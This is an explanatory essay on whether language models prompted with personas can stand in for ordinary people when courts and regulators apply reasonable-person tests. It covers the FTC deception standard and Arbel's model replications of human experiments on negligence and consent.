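# Using language models to simulate reasonable-person judgments about deception and harm

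## The reasonable person and the simulated respondent

The reasonable person is an imaginary figure that judges, juries and regulators use as a standard. To decide whether a driver was careless, a promise made a contract or an advertisement misleads, they ask how such a person would have acted or understood the words. Usually the judge or jury has supplied the answer. Researchers have begun to put these questions to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with instructions to answer as an ordinary member of the public might.

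*Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a 1999 New York case, is a popular classroom example of how judges decide on their own what a reasonable person would think, and *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints the opinion for law students. PepsiCo had advertised a scheme in which customers collected points from its drinks and exchanged them for branded goods. In the television commercial, a T-shirt cost 75 points and a leather jacket 1,450. At the end, a teenager landed a Harrier fighter jet next to his school's bicycle rack, and a caption priced the jet at 7,000,000 points. John Leonard learned that customers could also buy points for ten cents each. He raised about $700,000 through acquaintances and sent in an order form for one jet, which actually cost roughly $23 million. PepsiCo refused, and the dispute went to court.

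Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim without a trial. She held that the question was what an objective, reasonable person would have understood, not what PepsiCo had meant or Leonard had believed. She answered it by examining the commercial herself. She reasoned that the boy in it could barely be trusted with his parents' car keys, that no school would provide landing space for a pupil's jet, and that a fighter plane for $700,000 was too good to be true. Leonard would have lost anyway, because Wood also held that an advertisement of this sort is not an offer and that the law required a signed writing, which he did not have. The appeal court affirmed her decision for substantially the same reasons, in a ruling of a few lines that FindLaw publishes.

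Leonard had asked for a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation", since a federal judge comes from a narrow slice of American society. He had also asked to find out how other viewers had understood the commercial. Wood refused both requests. She reasoned that the belief that the commercial offered a jet would be no more or less reasonable if other people had shared it.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, starts with this case and asks how a judge in chambers can know what the teenagers PepsiCo was targeting thought of the commercial. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks a quick study with simulated viewers might have shaken Wood's confidence. Perhaps it would have, but Wood rejected evidence about real viewers, and on her view of the question, evidence about simulated ones would have been just as irrelevant. So before anyone asks whether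 a model can reproduce what ordinary people think, they need to settle whether the legal test at issue depends on what those people think.

### Description, ideal and mixture

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Tobia sorts theories of reasonableness by whether they base it on what is common, what is good, or both.

On the descriptive reading, the reasonable person does and thinks what people commonly do and think. The easiest example is the reasonable consumer, the standard courts and regulators use to decide whether advertising is deceptive. Tobia remarks that it would be strange to apply that standard while ignoring how advertisements actually mislead people.

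Other tests treat the reasonable person as an ideal. In *Healthcare at Home* (2014), a UK Supreme Court decision, Lord Reed discussed the man on the Clapham omnibus, the old English name for the reasonable man. He said that calling real passengers to testify about what they would have done would waste the court's time, even if a party could prove they were reasonable men, because the court sets the standard. American negligence law includes a similar idea. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the defendant argued that tugboats commonly sailed without a reliable radio. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole trade may lag behind, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

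The mixed reading fits the law of provocation, which can reduce murder to manslaughter if the killer was provoked in a way that would make a reasonable person lose control. An ideal person would not kill, however provoked, so the test has to allow for how people really behave, but it does not excuse everything the average person would do.

A simulation is most directly relevant to the descriptive reading, under which the court or regulator wants to know a fact about people, and a more accurate estimate of that fact is more useful. On Lord Reed's reading, even a flawless simulation helps little, because it reproduces the opinions of the passengers, which he excluded from consideration. Under a mixed test, a simulation can supply part of the test's content.

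Even in the descriptive case, what people do can differ from what they believe others do, and Tobia notes that a descriptive theory has to choose between them. Respondents, human or simulated, report beliefs. If most drivers speed but most people believe that most drivers keep to the limit, respondents will say that most drivers keep to the limit.

Legal scholars do not agree on one reading of reasonableness, though few would drop the descriptive element altogether. In *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues cite a survey of more than six hundred American law professors. In that survey, 84% accepted or leaned towards letting what is ordinary or customary inform judgments of reasonableness, 70% said the same of what is good, in the sense of just or fair, and 40% of what is efficient. More than half favoured both custom and goodness.

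### The Federal Trade Commission's deception test

The Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices advertising, set out its version of the descriptive test in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). With two commissioners dissenting, it said it would treat a sales practice as deceptive when the practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to them.

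The Commission can find an advertisement *likely to mislead* without showing that it deceived anyone. It considers the advertisement as a whole, including what the text implies and omits. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For implied claims, the commissioners often work out the meaning by studying the advertisement, much as Wood did, but in other cases they require outside evidence such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or surveys of the kind that litigants also commission.

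The Commission considers how consumers acting reasonably would understand a claim, so a seller is not liable for every misunderstanding. The Commission's example is a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It also does not usually pursue puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. However, it once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" for a television antenna, because alongside the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would make consumers readier to believe that the antenna was better than other types. A reading can be reasonable without being the most common one. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and a practice need only mislead a "significant minority".

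Under this part of the test, when advertising is aimed at a particular group, the Commission considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group. It judges a supposed cure marketed to the terminally ill by how it would affect an ordinary terminally ill person, who may be especially open to exaggerated hope, and a prescription-drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know. Had Wood applied this rule to PepsiCo's commercial, Wood would have asked how a reasonable teenager, rather than a reasonable person in general, would understand it. The outcome might well have been the same, since teenagers can recognise a joke.

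The false impression must also be material, meaning that it concerns something likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The Commission presumes materiality for express claims, for claims that significantly involve health or safety, and generally for claims about a product's cost or whether it works. For other claims, it may ask for evidence, which can again be a survey. The Commission considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so it treats materiality and injury as the same concept.

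Anyone using simulated consumers under this test therefore has to simulate the right group and capture the less common readings as well as the usual one. An average answer may hide the less common readings.

### Misleading, deceptive and harmful

None of the Commission's elements requires the seller to intend to deceive. Intent can serve as evidence, since the Commission presumes that the reading a seller intended is reasonable, but an honest seller can still break the rule. In ordinary speech and in research on AI systems, "deceptive" often implies intent, so misleading people and intending to mislead them need separate names.

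A statement is misleading if it is likely to leave its audience with a false belief, whatever the speaker intended and even if every word is true. For example, the maker of Listerine, a mouthwash, stated on the label that it killed germs by the million on contact, then immediately recommended it for general oral hygiene, bad breath, colds and the sore throats that colds bring. A mouthwash can kill germs without helping a cold. The Commission found that by placing the two statements together, the maker conveyed that Listerine could prevent, relieve or cure colds because it killed germs.

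An AI system's answer is deceptive, in the sense that matters for AI testing, if it serves an attempt to create a false belief, so deception depends on the speaker's aim. Suppose a chatbot repeats the germ claim to somebody with a cold. The answer is misleading but not deceptive if it merely reproduces familiar advertising copy, and it is both if it is part of an attempt to make the person believe in a cure. In the second case, the answer would still be deceptive if the person were a pharmacist who saw through it at once, though it would mislead nobody. A panel of readers, real or simulated, can give good evidence of what an audience would come to believe, but it has much less information about the answer's purpose.

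Harm is a separate question from deception. American law has a test for unfair practices that operates independently of the deception test, as the Federal Reserve explains in its guidance on bank supervision. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice may be unfair, deceptive or both. For example, makers of home insulation had no standard way of measuring how well their products insulated, so buyers could not protect themselves from a bad choice even when no seller had said anything misleading. The FTC therefore relied on unfairness to justify a general duty to disclose a standard figure. Harm can be even further removed from deception with chatbots, since accurate and perfectly understood instructions for something dangerous may injure people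 without creating a false belief. Whether an injury is likely depends on facts about chemistry, medicine or money, and ordinary readers' impressions are weak evidence about those facts.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

So far the three readings have been theories about law, but Tobia also tested them as theories of how people use the word "reasonable". In the first experiment, 48 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave the reasonable quantity of twenty things, such as calories eaten in a day and lies told in a week. Tobia compared their mean answers with the average and ideal quantities that participants in an earlier study by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe had given for the same items. If "reasonable" means either average or ideal, the answers should scatter on both sides of that quantity. Seventeen of the twenty fell between the two.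 For television, people put the average amount at four hours a day, the ideal at two and the reasonable at three.

When another 59 people answered the same questions while imagining themselves on a jury, the count rose to eighteen of twenty. The last experiment, with 217 people, used thirteen quantities closer to real disputes, such as the days someone may take to accept a contract or the notice a landlord gives before entering. Eleven of the thirteen fell between average and ideal, both with and without the jury framing, compared with about a third expected by chance.

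The relative weight of the average and the ideal is less settled. Tobia fitted a regression that predicted the reasonable quantity from both, with all quantities on a logarithmic scale. In the first experiment, the two had similar weight (coefficients of 0.57 for the average and 0.48 for the ideal). For the legal quantities without the jury framing, the ideal had much more weight than the average (0.81 against 0.18), and the average's coefficient was not statistically significant at Tobia's threshold. With the jury framing, both contributed again.

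The design also leaves doubt about whether individuals blend the average and the ideal, because different people supplied the averages, the ideals and the reasonable quantities, and the analysis compares group means. A mean between two and four hours could come from people who each blend the two considerations, or from a group in which half say two and half say four. The difference matters a good deal for the theory that "reasonable" is a single blended concept. It also matters to anyone building a simulation, because the two groups would have the same mean but very different distributions of answers.

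Tobia and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,351 people in ten countries, using 33 questions. They compared medians instead of means because a median is less likely to fall in the middle just because respondents split into two groups. In nine of the countries, the reasonable quantity lay between the average and the ideal, or matched one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India, the figure was 30%. Respondents there also put the ideal share of bullied schoolchildren above the average share, which suggests that something went wrong with the question or the answers. Counting ties as successes inflates these figures. For example, American respondents gave 24 hours as the average, the ideal and the reasonable notice from a landlord. Without ties, the pattern still holds for more than half the questions in every country except Lithuania, where it holds for 48.5%, and India, where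 it disappears.

The amounts varied widely between countries. Italians thought twenty loud events a year was reasonable for a football field near a quiet neighbourhood, while Americans thought ten was. The researchers warn against attributing such gaps to national character, since they recruited differently in each country and some translations were inexact. Still, a model that had learned how "reasonable" relates to average and ideal could reproduce the pattern the countries share but give an Italian court the amount Americans consider reasonable.

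Numbers of this kind don't measure how people picture the reasonable person when they judge a particular defendant. In the Stanford-led study *How to make a reasonable person* (2026), Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg wrote eleven fictional cases, including one in which a woman shoots her abusive husband as he attacks her. They listed fifteen features of each defendant: five demographic, five of character or taste, and five things the defendant had done. First, 150 people rated how relevant each feature was to the outcome, how much control the defendant had over it, and how normal it was. Then 200 others, in four groups, judged which features a reasonable person in the same situation would share, which would differ, which they themselves would change to undo the outcome, and which should define the legal standard.

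Participants built the reasonable person by starting with the defendant and changing a few features. They kept 59% of the features and marked only 6% as different, and 95% of those changes were to actions. In the shooting case, the main change was that a reasonable woman would have sought help after an earlier visit to the emergency room. Each extra point of normality on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of keeping a feature by 3.7, and each extra point of control multiplied the odds of changing it by 3.2. When asked to endorse a standard, participants preferred a generic reasonable person (68 out of 100) to one who shared the defendant's demographic traits (55) or dispositions (52). They were split on the last two standards, with many answers at one end of the scale or the other.

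### How a simulated respondent is made

A simulated respondent is one run of a language model whose answer the researcher counts as one person's survey response. Building a whole sample this way is called silicon sampling. Arbel's experiments show the usual steps.

The researcher picks a model and writes a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person. One of Arbel's prompts describes Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat, has a high school education, owns her home, is married without children and has an IQ of 102. It instructs the model to answer from her perspective, with her knowledge and values. The researcher then adds a scenario and a question with a fixed scale, such as rating from 1 to 7 how far a customer consented to a purchase. The researcher records the number and starts a fresh session with another persona. Arbel collected nearly 10,000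 such judgments from a range of models.

A model that sees two versions of a story side by side can infer which difference the experimenter cares about and adjust its answers. Arbel therefore uses a programming interface on which each session starts without memory of the others, and randomly assigns versions of the scenario to sessions. But a thousand sessions may not resemble a thousand people, because they all use the same trained model. If the model is wrong about how 61-year-olds think, the error will recur in every session that simulates one. Running more sessions gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer, but doesn't bring that answer any closer to the public's.

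The persona, Mary Alvarez, is the juror, never the defendant. She, or the model answering as her, still has to construct the reasonable person to whom she compares the defendant. Wu and colleagues' results describe the edits a faithful simulation should make.

Simulating respondents is easy to confuse with two simpler methods. The first is to ask a model for its own verdict on whether an advertisement is misleading. This produces a single opinion in the voice of a helpful assistant trained on a great deal of legal text. Arbel points out that asking a model to decide *Leonard v. PepsiCo* tests only recall, since the case and the commentary on it are in the training data. The second is to ask the model to predict what percentage of American adults would think that the commercial in that case offers a jet. The model then gives an estimate about the public without answering as any member of it.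 In a simulation, the model answers as a persona in each run, stating what that persona thinks the commercial offers, and the researcher counts the answers. The same model can give a different result under each method, so success with one is not evidence that the others work.

### Direction, level and spread

Researchers test simulated answers against a human benchmark, which is real people's answers to the same questions. The two can match in several senses. Suppose people read two versions of an advertisement, one with a clear disclaimer and one without, and rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that the product cures colds. H₁ and H₀ are the mean human ratings with and without the disclaimer, and S₁ and S₀ are the corresponding simulated means.

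Direction requires that S₁ − S₀ have the same sign as H₁ − H₀, and that the difference be too large to attribute to chance. If the disclaimer lowers belief among people, it must also lower belief among simulated respondents. Arbel defines success this way, partly because it avoids the question of whether a model's 6 means the same as a person's 6. This test is enough for choosing between two drafts of a disclaimer, but it cannot show whether the better draft is good enough.

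Level requires that S₁ be close to H₁ and S₀ close to H₀. If people rate the two versions 4 and 3.5 and a simulation rates them 6 and 3, the simulation gets the direction right but greatly exaggerates the disclaimer's effect. A high correlation between simulated and human ratings does not rule out such errors. Arbel cites a study by the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues in which a model's moral judgments correlated with people's at 0.95. This means the model ranks cases very much as people do, but the correlation would be the same if every model rating were a point too harsh.

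To match the spread of people's answers, a model's answers must fall at each point of the scale in similar proportions and, where groups disagree, put the right groups on each side. If half the public answers 1 and half answers 7, a model that always answers 4 matches the mean but nobody's actual answer. Arbel reports that James Bisbee and colleagues found a similar problem in opinion surveys, where simulated answers came close to the public's overall but matched the distribution poorly. Arbel also cites other researchers who have seen models reduce minority groups to stereotypes.

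Arbel argues that models favour majority views because they learn by predicting the next word, which rewards the most common pattern, and later training pulls them further towards what people in general prefer. He considers this "majoritarian bent" an advantage for simulating a reasonable person, but grants that it can marginalise minority views. Under the FTC's rule, it could lead to the wrong decision. If a fifth of reasonable consumers believe that the mouthwash cures colds, but every simulated consumer gives the majority's answer, the simulation will show no one misled by the label.

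## Carelessness judged by custom and by cost

Negligence law makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness, but lawyers disagree about how a reasonable person decides which precautions to take. One view is that a reasonable person follows custom, taking the precautions that others in the same position take. Another is that a reasonable person weighs costs. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident.

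Suppose a haulage firm buys older chemical trucks that add one percentage point to the risk of an explosion, and an explosion would do $5 million of damage. PL is then $50,000. Under Hand's formula, regardless of what other hauliers buy, the firm was careless if safer trucks would have cost an extra $25,000, but not if they would have cost an extra $75,000.

### The human experiment

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, presented this case and three others to 99 US residents on Mechanical Turk to test whether jurors judge carelessness by custom or by cost. In the other cases, a computer maker's monitors gave off radiation, a farm's damp hay caught fire, and a baldness treatment damaged a customer's skin. In each case, a company had considered and rejected a precaution, and somebody was hurt.

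Participants read a standard Delaware jury instruction and had to answer a question about it correctly before they could begin. Each case ended with the share of companies in the defendant's position that would have taken the precaution (10% or 90%) and what it would have cost (half or one and a half times the harm it was expected to prevent). Every participant saw all four combinations, each randomly matched to a different case.

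Each juror gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into a score from 0 to 21. A "not negligent" verdict scored 10 minus the confidence rating, and a "negligent" verdict scored 11 plus the rating, so a juror with a confidence of 7 scored either 3 or 18.

Custom mattered a good deal. The mean score rose by 4.98 points, from 10.27 when few companies would have taken the precaution to 15.25 when most would have, and the share of negligence verdicts rose from 49% to 77%. Cost moved the mean by only 1.11 points, from 12.20 to 13.31, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.134).

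These averages hide a lot of variation. Only 19 of the 99 participants followed custom in all four verdicts, and only five followed cost in all four. When few companies took the precaution and it cost more than it would save, 42% still found the defendant negligent.

To check whether the cost figures had been too close together, Jaeger reran the experiment with 111 people and a much wider gap. The precaution now cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times the expected harm. Custom moved scores by 3.02 points, while cost moved them by 0.18 points, opposite to the direction expected.

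Two further experiments left out cost and varied how common the precaution was, in five steps from 0% to 90%. Negligence verdicts rose from 48% to 82% when the defendants were companies, and from 28% to 74% when they were individuals, such as a driver who failed to see a man lying unconscious in the road. Jaeger found no clear jump at 50%, where a precaution becomes the majority practice. On average, people seem to treat custom as a matter of degree. They were also readier to blame companies than individuals, although the cases differed in other ways too.

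### Running the experiment on models

Arbel repeated the first of these experiments with language models, using a design he calls a silicon randomized controlled trial. Its separate sessions and random assignment are meant to prevent demand effects, in which participants work out what the experimenter wants and respond accordingly.

The researcher next compares differences instead of raw scores, which is meant to deal with recall. A model trained on thousands of negligence opinions may tend to blame hauliers whatever the facts. If that tendency adds three points to its score in both versions, subtracting one mean from the other removes them.

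Personas are meant to make the model answer less like an assistant, and Arbel ran the trials with and without them to see their effect. He also used eight models, all on the market in 2025, so that the result would not depend on how one company had trained its product. Four are American (GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4-Fast), three are Chinese (Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 Max), and one is French (Mistral Medium). The negligence study used seven of the eight.

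It produced 5,529 usable judgments. A positive number in the table means scores moved towards negligence when the precaution was common, or when it was worth its cost.

| Respondents | Effect of custom (points) | Effect of cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 people (Jaeger, first experiment) | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| 111 people (Jaeger, second experiment) | 3.02 | −0.18 |
| Models with personas (Arbel) | 9.71 | 4.41 |
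| Models without personas (Arbel) | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Custom outweighed cost for people and for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel treats this agreement as a successful replication of direction. That is true for custom but harder to claim for cost, because the models showed a large response to cost and people showed no reliable one.

With personas, the models reacted about twice as strongly to custom as people did and about four times as strongly to cost. Part of the gap on custom might arise because people judged four cases in a row, while each model session judged only one. The fairest comparison is therefore with each person's first case. In those cases, custom moved people's judgments by 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.2 in the second, still far less than the models' 9.71.

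The simulation may have exaggerated the effect because its jurors were too alike. A juror who always follows custom, with a confidence of 7, moves by 15 points between the two versions. Most people did not behave like that, so the human average was only 4.98. A simulation would produce a larger average from the same basic tendency if more respondents followed custom or if they stated their verdicts more confidently. Mean differences cannot show whether this happened.

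Mistral Medium's results were the closest to people's on both factors. That is a weak reason to choose it for the next case, because some combination of the seven models and two kinds of prompt was likely to come close to the human figures. Mistral Medium no longer led in Arbel's next replication, which was on consent.

Personas reduced the models' error on cost from 5.64 points to 3.30 but increased their error on custom from 3.52 to 4.73. They also brought the relative size of the two effects closer to the human ratio. The effect of custom was 4.5 times that of cost among people, 2.2 times among models with personas, and 1.3 times among models without them.

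*The Silicon Reasonable Person*, an earlier version of the article, reported the same experiment on twelve models, which erred in the opposite direction. Arbel found that they reacted to custom less than people did, with the closest model moving 2.6 points when given a persona, and that most showed no significant response to cost. Personas improved the match on custom but did almost nothing for cost. Custom mattered in both sets of results, but the size of its effect and the benefit of personas did not carry over from one set of models to the other. A correction factor derived from the first set would have increased the errors in the second.

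### Whether the models had read the answer

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, say that the training data of a model used for a simulated replication should contain no earlier data from the experiment, because the model may just repeat them. They add that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on an enormous amount of text.

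The possibility that the models were trained on the original study is especially difficult to deal with here. Jaeger's article appeared in 2021, about four years before the models came out, and is free to read on a law school's website. Its appendix prints the full scenarios, the jury instruction and the number of negligence verdicts in each condition. Arbel acknowledges that the models may have been trained on the studies he replicates. He addresses this by comparing differences between conditions, arguing that one session has no access to the score given in another.

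Subtraction answers only part of the worry. It removes a remembered level, such as a general belief that hauliers should reinforce their trucks, but the article reports a difference between conditions. Suppose a model has learned from the article, or from other work that discusses it, that jurors blame people who skip a common precaution. It will give a high score in a session where the scenario contains "90%" and a low score in one where it contains "10%", even if each session includes only one of the figures. Subtracting one score from the other preserves this remembered effect. Rewording the scenarios, which a summary on Arbel's website recommends, makes the text harder for a model to recognise but does not remove what the model has learned about jurors.

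The results are some evidence against simple copying. If the models had been reciting the article, cost would not have affected their judgments, but it did. Custom also affected their judgments more than it affected people's. It seems more likely that the models drew on a general association between blame and unusual conduct, which they could have learned from ordinary writing, though the article may also have contributed. A cleaner test would use a human experiment that was unpublished when the models were trained.

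Using separate sessions does not fully rule out demand effects either. The original scenarios end by telling respondents to assume that the two facts are true, so even someone who sees a single version can guess that those facts are supposed to matter. Jaeger had a good reply to this concern about the human participants, who ignored the cost figures and so were not just reacting to whatever they were told. That reply does not work for the models, because they reacted to both facts. It would help to add an irrelevant figure, such as the percentage of hauliers who paint their trucks blue. If that also changed the scores, part of the custom effect would probably be a response to being given a number.

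### What thousands of runs can establish

Arbel reports a p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰¹ for the custom effect with personas, which is the probability of seeing so large a gap by chance if custom made no difference to the sessions. This leaves no real doubt that these models respond to custom in these four stories. It supports a claim about people much less strongly, because the calculation counts every run as a separate piece of evidence.

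A little algebra shows why more runs don't help much. Let H be the true effect among people. Let c be the error that all models share, and let σ_b² be the variance of the further errors that differ from model to model. Let σ_w² be the variance from one run to the next. If a researcher averages *m* models with *n* runs each, the expected squared distance between the result and H is:

c² + σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)

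Extra runs shrink only the last term, while extra models also shrink the middle one. Neither affects c, which can be found only by comparing the models' answers with human answers. In this study, that comparison put the models' average 4.73 points too high on custom, and running many more sessions would have barely changed the gap.

If each model counts once, custom is ahead of cost in six of seven observations. Seven coin tosses would produce at least six heads about 6% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence somewhat, because the models learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. The study also used only four scenarios, all about companies that considered a precaution and rejected it, so it doesn't show how the models would judge the driver who failed to see a man in the road.

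Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, say that simulated respondents sometimes answer much as people do but are unreliable, and they focus on a different way to use them. The researcher runs a randomized experiment, collects answers from some human participants, and adds model predictions for all of them. The predictions supplement the human data rather than replace it. This gives up part of the saving that makes simulation attractive, but gives the researcher real answers with which to detect an error like c.

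### Where the weight on cost came from

Arbel finds it striking that the models put custom first, because legal textbooks stress costs and benefits. He argues that a model reciting doctrine would have put cost first, so the models must have learned from the way ordinary people talk about carelessness. But legal writing does not uniformly favour cost, which weakens the argument. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the factors in Hand's formula as primary, but it also treats compliance with custom as evidence of reasonable care. Jaeger cites a scholar who found that no state defines negligence by the formula. The Delaware instruction uses the phrases "ordinary care" and "ordinarily prudent" person, and Jaeger concedes that this wording may favour custom, so a model could put custom first just by following such an instruction.

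The models' response to cost, however, looks like something they might have learned from legal and economic texts. It was strongest when they answered as assistants, without personas, and fell by about a third when they were given the personas of ordinary people. Arbel cannot rule out that personas only add noise, but noise alone would not explain why the response to custom grew at the same time.

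Another possibility is that people do care about cost but 99 participants were too few to show it. The 95% confidence interval for the human effect (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.35 to 2.56 points. That range includes a modest effect, but not an effect of 4.41 points or the 6.75 points that models showed without personas.

The verdicts contain one hint that cost matters. When few companies took the precaution, 55 of the 99 participants found the defendant negligent if the precaution was worth its cost, and 42 did if it was not. Some jurors may consider cost when custom gives the defendant an excuse. But the difference nearly disappeared in the second experiment, where the numbers were 66 and 64 out of 111, even though the gap in cost was much wider. The test statistic in that experiment implies an interval of about −1.5 to 1.1 points for the overall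 effect of cost, so a shortage of participants explains little of the difference between people and models.

The models may be better than the participants at reading the figures, so this still does not prove that they absorbed doctrine. People doing small paid tasks online can easily skim a paragraph about expected losses, and the comprehension question covered only the jury instruction. If that explains the difference, jurors who had listened to an accountant explain the numbers for an hour might judge more like the models, but Jaeger's data cannot show whether they would.

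Researchers could learn more by giving the models the figures from the second experiment. Hand's formula depends only on whether the precaution costs less than the expected harm, so a model that applied it should give the same verdicts whether the precaution costs half the expected harm or a ninth of it. A model that was reacting to the size of the numbers should respond more strongly to the wider gap.

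## Lies to a buyer and hidden fees

When a seller lies, a court may need to know whether the buyer still agreed to the deal and whether the lie concerned something the buyer cared about. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) found that ordinary people do not think a buyer consented less when the lie mattered more to the buyer. Arbel tested whether language models share this intuition.

### The toy and the reward points

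One of Sommers's stories is about Steve, who has a shop's loyalty card and will earn a free trip to Europe if he spends $1,000 on qualifying purchases within three months. He is close to the target, so he orders a $50 toy to give to a charity. In one version, the salesperson tells him the toy is a bicycle, but a camera arrives. In the other, the salesperson tells him the purchase counts towards the trip, but it doesn't, because he made it on a weekend. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Steve had consented, and guessed how much the misstated fact mattered to him.

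Sommers wrote the two versions to decide between two explanations for the results of an earlier experiment, in which 152 people rated how far a woman had consented to sex with a man who deceived her. The average rating was 26 out of 100 when he impersonated his twin brother, whom she was dating, 46 when he lied about having HIV, and 79 when he lied about being married. One explanation is that people care more about who their partner is than about whether he is married. The other is that the partner's identity is part of what she agreed to, while his marriage is only a fact about him.

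The two explanations lead to opposite predictions in Steve's case. The lie about the bicycle changes what he is buying, but he hardly cares because he is giving it away. He still gets exactly the toy he ordered when the lie is about the points, but that lie removes his reason for ordering it.

Two other stories had the same structure. In one, a man volunteers for a medical demonstration to help students learn, and the professor lies either about whether they will learn anything new or about which part of his body will be examined. Each of the 604 participants read one version of one story, so about 100 people saw each version. Across the three stories, people thought the victim cared more about one of the two lies, yet they rated consent higher under that lie. Sommers reports statistical tests of these differences. Arbel gives average importance ratings of 6.31 for the lie about the points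 and 5.46 for the lie about the product, and average consent ratings of 4.72 and 3.68, respectively.

### Why the answers conflict with the law

Under what Sommers calls the canonical view, a material lie defeats consent. We require consent so that people can decide according to what matters to them, and they can't do that if someone has misinformed them about it. In an 1888 New York kidnapping case, a man persuaded a young woman to board a steamship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. She knew where the ship was going, but the court treated her consent as if she had never given it. By the same reasoning, Steve's consent should be weaker when the salesperson lies about the points.

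However, courts have also used an older distinction, under which a lie about the thing itself (fraud in the factum) prevents consent but a lie about a side issue (fraud in the inducement) does not. Critics object that nobody has a principled way to tell the two apart, but the participants' answers roughly follow the distinction. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for a way to identify the essence of an act without relying on people's views about consent. A linguistic test built around the word "by" predicted consent judgments, but another that asks what someone is "basically doing" did not.

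The older distinction weakens one of Arbel's arguments. He reasons that a model repeating legal doctrine would find less consent under the lie about the points, so a model that finds more must have learned the intuition from ordinary people. But a model trained on texts about fraud in the factum could also find more consent by repeating doctrine.

### The replication

Arbel gave Steve's story to eight models, using separate sessions and random assignment as in his negligence study. He wrote 202 personas, assigned each to one of the lies, and ran each persona on every model, for 1,616 judgments. He then collected another 1,616 without personas. The table shows the results with personas. The models' differences are calculated from unrounded averages.

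| Rating (1 to 7) | People | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, lie about the points | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Importance, lie about the product | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Difference in importance | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| Consent, lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Consent, lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Difference in consent | 1.04 | 0.35 |

Both differences were in the same direction in models as in people. Seven of the eight models showed the effect on importance, and seven showed the effect on consent, which Arbel counts as a successful replication. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on consent, but its slight difference in the opposite direction could easily be chance.

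The sizes of the effects are much less accurate. The models exaggerated the difference in importance by about two thirds and reproduced only a third of the difference in consent. In the negligence study they had exaggerated both effects, which is the more familiar error. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites earlier research, covering 156 experiments in psychology and management, which found that models often magnify effects. A researcher who halved the models' effects because of the negligence study would have made the estimate for consent worse.

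The models also rated consent far lower than people did, whichever lie the salesperson told. Their ratings were 1.60 lower for the lie about the product and 2.30 lower for the lie about the points. People leaned towards saying that Steve had consented despite the lie about the points, with ratings above the scale's midpoint of 4, while the models' ratings were well below it.

The low ratings probably also explain why the difference between the lies shrank. On a scale that starts at 1, people's averages for consent were 2.68 and 3.72 points above the bottom, and the models' were 1.08 and 1.42, or 40% and 38% as far from the bottom. If both figures had been 39%, a human difference of 1.04 would have become 0.41, not far from the 0.35 that Arbel observed. Two pairs of averages cannot establish that the models shrink every answer in this proportion, but the calculation shows a limit of comparing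 differences instead of raw scores. Subtraction removes an error that shifts every answer by the same amount, but an error that compresses the answers towards one end of the scale also shrinks the differences between them.

As in the negligence study, the models may have been trained on the original experiment, since Sommers's article includes the whole story. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four older models matched people's judgments on thirty moral scenarios, but the match weakened after small changes in wording. For example, people objected to trapping stray cats but not to trapping rats. A similar test of the consent result could change the story so that Steve wants the bicycle for his daughter and doesn't care about the points, then compare the models' judgments with those of a new group of people.

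### The safety-training explanation

Arbel suggests that post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into a useful and safe assistant, may have made the models strict about consent. A model that has learned never to treat a deceived person as consenting to sex or surgery might apply the same rule to someone deceived into buying a toy. He calls this speculative and says his design cannot identify the cause, though he later labels the low ratings "safety alignment" as if he had established this explanation.

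His strongest clue is that personas corrected one error but not the other. When the models rated the importance of the lie about the points, about 73% of their ratings were the maximum of 7 without personas, compared with about 42% with them. Personas did not bring consent ratings up to the human level. This suggests that the two errors have different causes, but does not show that safety training is one of them.

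Other research makes the suggestion plausible. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments about assisted death. People changed their judgments when the text emphasised the agony involved, but most models did not. The researchers attribute the difference to rigid safety guardrails, but they too are inferring a cause from the pattern of answers.

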